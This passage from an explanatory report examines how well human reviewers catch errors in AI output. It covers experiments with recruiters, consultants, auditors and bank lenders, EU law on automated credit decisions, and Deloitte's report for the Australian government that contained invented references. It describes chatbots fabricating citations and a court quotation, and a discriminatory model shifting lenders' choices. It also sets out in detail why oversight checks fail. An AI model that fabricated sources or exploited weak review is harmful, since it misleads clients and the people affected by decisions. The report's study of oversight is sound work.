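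As the AI improves, P moves toward 0 or 1 for more applicants, so fewer cases seem doubtful enough to investigate. A growing share of the remaining errors are ones where the signal was strong but wrong, and she doesn't investigate those. The table works through a case where half the applicants are good and C is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of cases the reviewer investigates | Errors left after review | Detection rate |
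|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 96% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 89% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 81% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 76% |

The detection rate falls throughout the table. Between 75% and 85%, it falls so fast that the better AI leaves more errors in the final decisions. Above 85%, the AI makes so few errors that the total falls again, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. A falling detection rate is therefore not always a reason to prefer a worse tool, but a bank cannot assume that the rate it measured for its reviewers still holds after a model upgrade.

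The reviewer in this model skips checks because they are rarely worth the effort, not because she is lazy or biased. Her decision depends on how the effort of checking compares with the harm from a mistake, as she experiences them. If mistakes mattered ten times as much to her, so that C fell to 0.01, she would investigate 83% of cases with the 85% AI and leave errors in only 0.06%. This supports increasing review with materiality, but a large loss to the bank changes her behaviour only if some of it matters to her too. The model also assumes that investigation never fails, which overstates how reliable human reviewers are.

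### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% accurate, and told them which accuracy to expect. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

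| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, those with the better AI took about as long as recruiters with none. So the experiment shows that a weaker AI makes people more careful at least as much as it shows that a better one makes them careless. The number of clicks to open parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, barely differed.

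The more famous result, that people decide better with worse AI, is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point (p = 0.52). It comes close to conventional significance (p = 0.06) only on a 10-point scale that also includes recruiters' confidence in each decision.

Dell'Acqua doesn't report detection rates, but his averages allow a rough estimate. Out of 100 applications, the better AI is wrong on 15, and recruiters overruled it on about 26. They finished with 74 correct decisions, so they must have fixed about 8 of its errors and spoiled about 18 of its correct recommendations. The weaker AI is wrong on 25, and recruiters overruled it on about 47. By the same arithmetic, they fixed about 24 errors and spoiled about 23 correct recommendations. These estimates put the detection rate at around half with the better AI and nearly 100% with the weaker one. The second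 figure is suspiciously high for people who got 28% of decisions wrong on their own, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

This also explains why, as Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters would have been right about ten points more often if they had simply followed the 85% accurate AI. He concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks. As with Skitka's simulator aid, whether he is right depends on the relative cost of the mistakes. A reviewer who fixes 8 errors for every 18 she introduces does more good than harm if an error she fixes costs more than about 2.3 times as much as one she introduces. A bank could test this on its own overrides before deciding.

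Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time. He notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. They described the better AI's performance as "very well" instead of "well" and its mistakes as "a few" instead of "some", and recruiters may have responded to those words.

Experience seems to have made recruiters more willing to overrule the AI. This helped those using the 75%-accurate AI but hurt those using the near-perfect one, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. Senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study had an advantage over the recruiters, because they could use the system's confidence score to see where overruling it was most likely to improve the result.

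### Consultants and a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in which 758 consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

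About half of the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, a job the researchers had checked GPT-4 could do well. Across the conditions with AI, they completed 12.2% more of the assigned tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other 373 received a business case with company figures and interviews, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would make mistakes without human guidance. AI lowered the share of correct answers on that case.

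| Business case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written answer, as rated by graders | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 could have caught the error. They were working in their own field, their performance affected their bonuses, and most of their colleagues solved the case without AI. But they had no warning that this case differed from the many that GPT-4 handled well, and they spent less time on it.

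The prompting guide may have made things worse. The 11-point gap between the two GPT-4 groups is only borderline significant given their size, so it could be due to chance. But the effect is plausible, because a guide that makes people better at getting answers from a tool also makes them more comfortable with it, without helping them notice wrong answers. Firms that count prompting courses as a safeguard should probably not expect them to reduce over-reliance.

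Consultants who used AI gave less accurate answers on average, but their answers scored higher for coherence. A partner who judged the work by its coherence would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often. A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government contained invented references, which shows that errors in polished work can reach a client.

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and current models might well solve this case, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate theirs. The consultants' behaviour is more likely to have persisted, because they could not tell which tasks the model would fail, and a better model changes which tasks those are without making them easier to identify.

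### How reviewers respond to errors and labels

People might learn an AI tool's limits from the mistakes they see it make. An error on an easy task should be especially alarming, because it suggests that the tool could fail anywhere. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

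Seeing more errors made people less willing to use the tool. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The type of error made no significant difference to bids, which averaged $0.23 after easy-task failures and $0.25 after hard-task ones (p = 0.161). Easy-task failures did lower people's stated expectations of how useful AI would be, which is another case in which attitudes and reliance did not match.

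The bids also fell less than they arguably should have. If the tool succeeded on new diagrams as often as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would be worth $0.45 to someone who had seen one error and $0.25 to someone who had seen five. The difference is 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may reasonably have thought that the demonstration was a poor guide to how they would do. The experiment also measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people checked its output. Still, an analyst who catches an LLM adding up a column wrongly may not conclude that she should check its other sums.

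How a firm describes its AI could also affect how people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The finance managers reviewed budget reports. The researchers told some managers that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest that it was a human employee called Alex. They scored each review from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of her flags that were real errors.

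On average the label made no detectable difference to managers' scores, which were 0.48 in the AI tool group and about the same in the other two groups. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts (23% of managers in the initial survey). In that subgroup, the "AI employee" label lowered the score by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%. It also increased requests for a further review by 22 percentage points, even though managers lost money by asking for one they didn't need. Managers given that label also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

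If this is right, it is a problem for firms with several layers of approval, because each reviewer would check less and pass more on to the next. But the evidence is thin. If the 23% also holds for the final sample, the subgroup contains about 190 people spread over three labels. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention a split by organisational chart, although the full analysis plan is not public. BCG's summary of an article on the study, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), reports that managers found 18% fewer errors under the "employee" label but doesn't mention that there was no average effect. Until someone repeats the experiment, the low scores in every group are the safer finding. The participants were senior people who regularly review such documents, and they knew their task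 was to find errors.

### Auditors who discount AI

Audit regulators have tended to worry that auditors will trust AI too much. According to an opinion piece in Accounting Today, the acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, warned in December 2025 that over-reliance on AI threatens auditors' professional scepticism. But the best-known experiment on auditors and AI found that auditors trusted AI too little.

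Benjamin Commerford and colleagues published a study of auditors' reliance on AI in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it did not involve a chatbot. They asked auditors to assess a complex estimate by a client's management that was contradicted by evidence from the audit firm. Some auditors learned that this evidence came from the firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure, especially when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

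Suppose a bank estimates its losses on bad loans at £20 million, and an AI system at the auditor's firm estimates them at £26 million. An auditor who relies too little on AI, and discounts the higher estimate because a machine produced it, will let the bank report a higher profit than she otherwise would. Relying too much on management would have the same result.

Expertise doesn't explain why the auditors behaved differently from the accountants and consultants, because all three groups were professionals in their own field. A more promising explanation is the amount of work that each answer creates. Accepting a proposed journal entry or a finished business case saves time. Accepting that a client's estimate is £6 million too low means arguing with the client and defending a model that the auditor may not be able to explain. People may lean toward whichever answer lets them finish. No experiment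 here tested that directly, and the executives who raised their Nvidia forecasts after consulting ChatGPT saved no work by doing so. Still, the explanation suggests a simple precaution. A firm could require a written reason when an auditor overrides AI evidence against a client, as well as when she accepts AI evidence in the client's favour.

An audit firm could find out which problem it has by measuring it. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality, and that any figures they kept mostly covered how much staff used the tools. Usage figures do not measure over-reliance, because a junior who accepts every doubtful entry and a senior who checks each one both count as users. A firm could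 learn more by planting known errors in a sample of AI drafts, as Wiles and colleagues did, and counting how many its own reviewers find.

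## Lending recommendations in Europe: an experiment and the law

European Union law relies on human oversight to protect people when AI helps decide who gets a loan. The EU's data protection rules restrict decisions made by a computer alone. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require that a person can oversee and overrule credit-scoring systems. Both laws depend on that person noticing when a recommendation is wrong or unfair and intervening. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals do this.

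### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To imitate a loan, they told each applicant that a banker might lend them 100 points, which would grow to 300, and asked how many they would pay back. Applicants did not have to repay anything, and on average they said they would repay 108. To imitate a job, the same people added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes, and averaged 61. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant performed, including those nobody picked, whereas a real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

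The researchers then used these results to train random forests, predictive models that combine the votes of many decision trees. The experiment therefore tested reliance on grades and recommendations, not on text from an LLM. One version, which the researchers call "generic" or discriminatory, used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Its fairness was limited because income can partly stand in for gender where men earn more.

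In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. Of the participants, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the discriminatory one. The AI gave every applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told participants which AI they had, warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and left everyone free to disagree with the AI. Bankers earned €4.30 for every 100 points that one of their chosen applicants repaid.

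The professionals made little use of the recommendations. When the two applicants' grades differed by two levels, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
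|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

AI did not improve the professionals' choices, and the choices of those without AI did not differ significantly from random picks. Professionals in both sectors would have done better to follow the AI every time. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the models learned from the same group of applicants whom the professionals then judged. The bankers also had little reason to try hard, since always following the discriminatory AI would have earned them only about ten extra points, or 43 cents. Years of reading payslips also may not help anyone predict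 how much a stranger will give back in a game, which depends largely on generosity.

### Whether oversight corrected the discrimination

Without AI, the professionals as a group somewhat favoured women, and the Germans among them favoured German applicants over Italian ones. The fair AI removed the gender gap, but the German professionals still favoured German applicants. The discriminatory AI shifted choices against Italian applicants, even among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI.

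The researchers' accounts of how the discriminatory AI affected gender bias differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the full report finds that the preference for women weakened overall and reversed among male professionals. In both accounts, the AI moved people toward its own bias, and human oversight did not prevent this.

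Oversight diluted the bias because choosing almost at random weakens any pattern in the recommendations. It weakens the useful part of the advice just as much, so the professionals lost most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the 55% figure supports this for the group as a whole. But the effect of the discriminatory AI's grades remained after the researchers allowed for applicants' other characteristics, so the professionals still picked up some of its bias.

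The economist T. A. Khan has argued that even an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a loan officer prefers men, and lends to a woman only if he expects her to repay at least 20 points more than the man she is competing with. If an accurate AI shows that she will repay 10 points more, he picks the man. Without the AI he has to guess, and sometimes he overestimates her lead at 30 points and lends to her. The experiment gives some reassurance, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

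Participants rated the discriminatory AI as just as fair as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. A bank that asks its loan officers to tick a box confirming that they exercised independent judgement will therefore learn very little about whether they did. This matters under EU law because a customer's rights can depend on how heavily a lender relies on a score.

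### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Safeguards still apply to these decisions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, for instance, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rule gives firms an incentive to put a human reviewer at the end of the process and argue that the reviewer made the decision.

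That was roughly the defence of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which rejected the complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

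In December 2023 the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated profiling. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, its calculation met the last condition too.

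The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to, but usually couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this gap by treating the score itself as the decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

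Under this reasoning, the legal outcome depends on how heavily people rely on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score becomes a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from consumers with low scores. The first bank refuses 980 of them. At the second, loan officers read the payslips and bank statements, and approve 350. The credit agency used the same formula for everyone, but its scores play a determining role at the first bank and probably not at the second. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bank that refuses 80% of low scorers can't be sure whether its reliance qualifies. A credit agency may not even know how its customers use its scores.

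The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another, but similar reasoning suggests that a bank's own AI has in effect made the decision if the loan officer accepts nearly all its recommendations. Someone applying for a €15,000 car loan could use this argument, but the manufacturer seeking £4 million could not, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

A bank could respond by recording how often its officers overrule the AI, which would be much better evidence than asking them. But a high override rate does not show that the review is effective. In the JRC experiment, professionals went against even the strongest recommendations about 45% of the time. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, Article 22 would probably not have applied, because those recommendations would hardly have played a determining role. Yet the discriminatory AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.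 Across 10,000 pairs, a shift from 50% to 55% changes 500 outcomes. Rejected applicants can still bring a claim under discrimination law, but without Article 22's right to an explanation, they may never learn that an AI had recommended against them.

### What the AI Act requires of the overseer

The GDPR gives people extra rights when a decision is too heavily automated, whereas the AI Act is meant to make human review effective. The Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The classification depends on a system's purpose, so it would also cover an LLM that a bank had set up to assess consumers, but not a tool that assesses companies.

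Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. A separate provision requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles the American idea of effective challenge, although the AI Act puts less emphasis on independence.

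Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, and in Skitka's simulator it reduced only commission errors. The JRC participants had much of what Article 14 requires, including an explanation of each grade, a warning about discrimination and complete freedom to disagree. They still gave the discriminatory AI as much weight as the fair one.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes another difficulty for a bank that wants to test its overseers. To tell whether automation bias has influenced someone, the bank must know what the right decision was. For accuracy, it can at least wait to see which borrowers default. But Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, and people disagree about what a fair decision is. Suppose the provider designed its system to approve men and women at equal rates, while the bank thinks fairness means treating applicants with the same default risk alike.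 If an overseer rejects a recommendation that follows the provider's definition, it is unclear whether she has corrected an error or introduced one.

The Act also gives little guidance on how much review each decision needs. Its high-risk classification reflects the materiality of credit scoring as a use case, so a €500 overdraft falls in the same class as a €500,000 mortgage. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it contains no scale, so a European bank has to decide for itself how review should differ between the two loans. Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management and Jersey's materiality ladder grade controls more explicitly.

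It has some time to do so. The high-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date for credit assessment as 2 December 2027. Some existing systems will have longer. Under the original Act, a system already on the market when the obligations began would be exempt from most of them until its design changed significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies this grace period. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

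### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

The technology policy scholar Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. People struggle to judge an algorithm's quality, they defer to it when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

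Green wrote about government, but the argument applies readily to a bank. Suppose a bank knows that its credit model makes poor predictions for recent immigrants. It could fix the model, stop using it for them, or ask loan officers to "exercise judgement" in such cases. The last option is cheaper and looks responsible. But if the officers cannot tell which predictions are poor, the immigrants are no better off, and the bank has less reason to fix the model.

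One response to poor oversight is to design it better. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes building human judgement into several stages, including design and real-time monitoring, so that oversight does not depend entirely on one person at the end. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, consider human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit applications. For example, a model may treat a gap in an applicant's earnings as a warning sign, when a short conversation would reveal that she was on parental leave.

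The JRC experiment supports Green's claim that oversight often fails, but it doesn't show whether people are unable to oversee AI or had no reason to. The bankers earned money when loans were repaid and nothing for being fair. The discriminatory AI's recommendations were worth 4.9 points more per loan than the fair AI's, so bankers who wanted to maximize their earnings had a reason to accept the discrimination. On average, participants gave fairness and efficiency about equal weight. The 13 interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests first and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Paying and instructing loan officers differently might change this, but the experiment did not test it.

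The professionals also lacked the main advantage that a human reviewer might have, because they saw exactly the same characteristics as the AI and could not ask for a document or speak to an applicant. The result therefore applies to an officer who sees only the model's inputs and its recommendation, which is the cheapest way to run a review. A bank can learn little from it about an officer who telephones the woman with the gap in her earnings.

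The experiment did not measure whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems. SCHUFA's defence is a better example of Green's concern, because the agency cited lenders' decisions as a reason Article 22 did not apply to its scores. But the CJEU examined how lenders behaved and rejected the argument, so a court can look beyond a nominal human decision when there is evidence of reliance. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy and data quality, which a provider cannot avoid by pointing to an overseer.

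The two sides differ mainly on who bears the burden of proof. Green would have an agency produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and someone who believes that good design can fix oversight should be willing to provide it. Green has the better argument, because professionals who had a warning, an explanation and the power to refuse did no better than chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's own summary, recommends clearer guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment tested none of them. Until a bank has tested its reviewers on cases with known answers, it should assume that they catch few of the AI's errors.

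Discrimination is easier to detect by monitoring outcomes across many decisions than by reviewing files one at a time. Suppose a model approves 60% of German applicants and 50% of equally creditworthy Italians. Every refusal can look reasonable by itself. By standard statistical rules, a bank would need nearly 400 applicants of each nationality to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A loan officer who sees a dozen files a day will not notice it, however well trained, but an analyst with a year of the bank's decisions could find it quickly.

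### Human checks at several points

Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, also do not want to leave all the checking to one person at the end. In *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a 2026 Bloomberg report in The Business Times, the EBA's head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, says that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points in a long chain of AI processes. She also thinks that more complex models need more human control. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepts a high degree of automation for identity checks on customers and for fraud detection, provided that banks keep at least a minimum level of "human on the loop", which usually means someone who monitors the system and can stop it but does not approve each result.

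These are remarks in interviews, not formal rules, but they suggest that a credit assessment should get more intensive review than an identity check. Meanwhile, banks plan to employ fewer of the people who might do this review. HSBC, for example, is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will help it shrink its middle and back offices.

Checking early helps because later steps can hide an error. Suppose an AI system reads applicants' payslips, calculates what they can afford, scores them and drafts a recommendation. It misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €5,200. Someone who compares the figure with the payslip will probably notice, but a reviewer at the end sees a good score and a sensible paragraph about affordability, both correctly derived from the wrong income.

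Suppose this happens in 200 of 10,000 applications. If a check against the payslip catches 80% of the errors, it finds 160. A final reviewer who catches 30% would find 60 working alone, or 12 of the 40 that the payslip check misses, so the two checks together find 172. But people may take less care when they know someone else is also checking. If that halves both detection rates, the payslip check finds 80 errors and the final reviewer finds 18 of the remaining 120. The bank would then pay for two checks and catch 98 errors, when one careful payslip check would catch 160.

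## Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Several checks in a row can also fail because nobody makes the one comparison that would expose the error. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, that cited nonexistent books and articles and quoted a nonexistent court ruling. Deloitte's project team, whoever reviewed its work, and the client all had a chance to notice these errors. Many of their letters and emails are now public, so outsiders can follow much of what each did.

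### The commission and the errors

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss the obligations attached to their welfare payments, for example by pausing the payments. Software applies the penalties automatically. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the software did what the law and the department's own policies required. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, put the fee at A$440,000. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance on 18 June 2025 and a final report on 4 July. It heavily criticised the system, finding poor documentation, undetected defects and a punitive design that made the effects of errors worse.

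Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that some of the sources looked wrong, and the *Australian Financial Review* published his concerns on 22 August. Six footnotes cited a 2021 book about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that no such book existed. The report also attributed a nonexistent article to another academic, Carolyn Adams.

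*Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (Australian Financial Review, 2025) describes a more serious error that Rudge found a few days later. Deloitte had attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment by "Justice Davis" in a case about "robo-debt", an earlier scheme in which the government automatically raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The judge's name is Davies, and the case ended in consent orders, which record what the parties agreed and have no paragraph 25 or 26. The case number in Deloitte's footnote belongs to an unrelated migration dispute.

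Deloitte first told journalists that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". On 8 September Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed. The department published a corrected report on 3 October.

### How the invented sources got in

Deloitte used generative AI for two purposes. The first was to help analyse the software's code. Deloitte had proposed this to the department with a list of risks and safeguards. The department assessed the proposal and agreed to a tool that ran inside its systems.

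The second use came at the end of the project. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said the team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist for what it called publishing tasks. The team asked the AI to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case. It also gave the AI the source list and draft citations, and asked it to "complete and format" the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte attributed the citation errors to these tools.

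Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, can add information that was not in the draft. If a draft footnote reads "Burton Crawford on Centrelink, 2021", a language model can supply a convincing title, publisher and page range. The false book probably arose this way, but nobody outside Deloitte can confirm it because the firm has not published the prompts or the source list. The safeguards covered the code analysis, which looked risky, but the errors came from a task that looked clerical. A firm can easily make the same mistake if it rates the materiality of an AI application by the name of the task.

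The published disclosure made this harder to see because the corrected report mentioned only the approved tool for technical work and left out the two tools that Deloitte had linked to the errors. Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that nobody had told her department that Deloitte attributed them to generative AI. Deloitte withdrew its claim in a letter of 12 September, which HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes.

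### Who could have caught the errors

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a footnote-by-footnote audit that its staff made after the errors became public. The audit has about 140 entries for the final report, and staff marked about a third for review. Many of these had small faults, such as a wrong year or an outdated link, but in about 20 cases staff could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist.

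These figures make it possible to estimate how much work a useful check would have taken. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume one minute to compare a citation with a list and three minutes to look one up.

| Reviewer | What the letters and emails document | A check likely to expose the problem | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Used AI to complete and format citations | Compare every citation with the original source list | 2–3 hours |
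| Deloitte's internal review | Corrected some errors and missed others | Look up ten references chosen at random | 30 minutes |
| The department | Reported broken links and missing page numbers | Find the quotation in the court's orders | 10 minutes |

The project team's comparison would have worked only if its source list was sound. If the list had gaps, someone would have had to look up every reference, which would have taken about seven hours in a six-month project.

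A reviewer without time to check every reference could have checked a random sample. If 20 of 140 references are untraceable, a sample of ten has about an 80% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 20 has a 96% chance. Some untraceable references are real works cited with the wrong title, but even one failed search would have been a reason to check the rest. Sampling works well here because the review covers the whole document, and one bad reference can delay its publication.

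The department's own check is unusually well documented. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, of which nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. She proposed that her colleagues return any comments on 2 July and that Deloitte deliver the final version on 4 July. Her list included a broken link in footnote 47. Footnote 48 cited the book that does not exist. That citation looked complete and had no link, so a check for broken links could not find it.

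The department had already seen the book cited in the statement of assurance that Deloitte delivered two weeks earlier. In that statement, Deloitte claimed that the team had reviewed the academic literature and, in a footnote, gave the book as an example. The department could also have checked the quotation without any expertise in AI, because the Commonwealth government had been the defendant in the case.

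What happened inside Deloitte is less clear. On 2 September the firm wrote that it had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against source materials, and that a review of the output had caught some errors. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if somebody read the citations without opening the sources. The department's secretary later told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a newspaper account of the hearing.

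The most likely explanation is that nobody traced all the references, but this is an inference. The public documents do not show who the reviewer was, how long the review took or which sources, if any, the reviewer opened. They also do not show whether the department skipped the check because it trusted Deloitte to have done it. If it did, this was a case of people taking less care because someone else was also checking. Either way, training was not enough, which is consistent with Skitka's finding that students made as many errors after being trained to verify every instruction.

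Tracing references can miss errors too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on Centrelink's debt system was number 2 of 2017, but Deloitte cited it as number 3 in five footnotes. The department's staff flagged the mistake in three of them and marked the other two as accurate, even though they were looking specifically for citation errors and already knew that Deloitte's report contained many.

Correcting the report also took several attempts. On 22 August Deloitte sent the department a list of replacement references and assured it that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Within five days, the journalist's questions about the invented quotation showed that this was wrong. Deloitte then did a fuller review under its chief risk officer, with the citations done by hand, and produced the version dated 26 September. A third version replaced it in February 2026 "to address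 identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which does not list the corrections.

### Whether the findings still stand

Deloitte maintains that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. In October the department agreed that the substance of the review was intact. Rudge thinks the recommendations can no longer be trusted, because the report relied on a flawed method that Deloitte had not originally disclosed and because, in his view, AI had done the core analysis.

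Whether correcting the references would fix the report depends partly on when the errors entered it. If Deloitte drew its conclusions from real sources and a chatbot later garbled the footnotes, the conclusions would be unaffected, and restoring the correct references would be enough. But if Deloitte wrote the claims first and then sought references for them, those claims never had any support.

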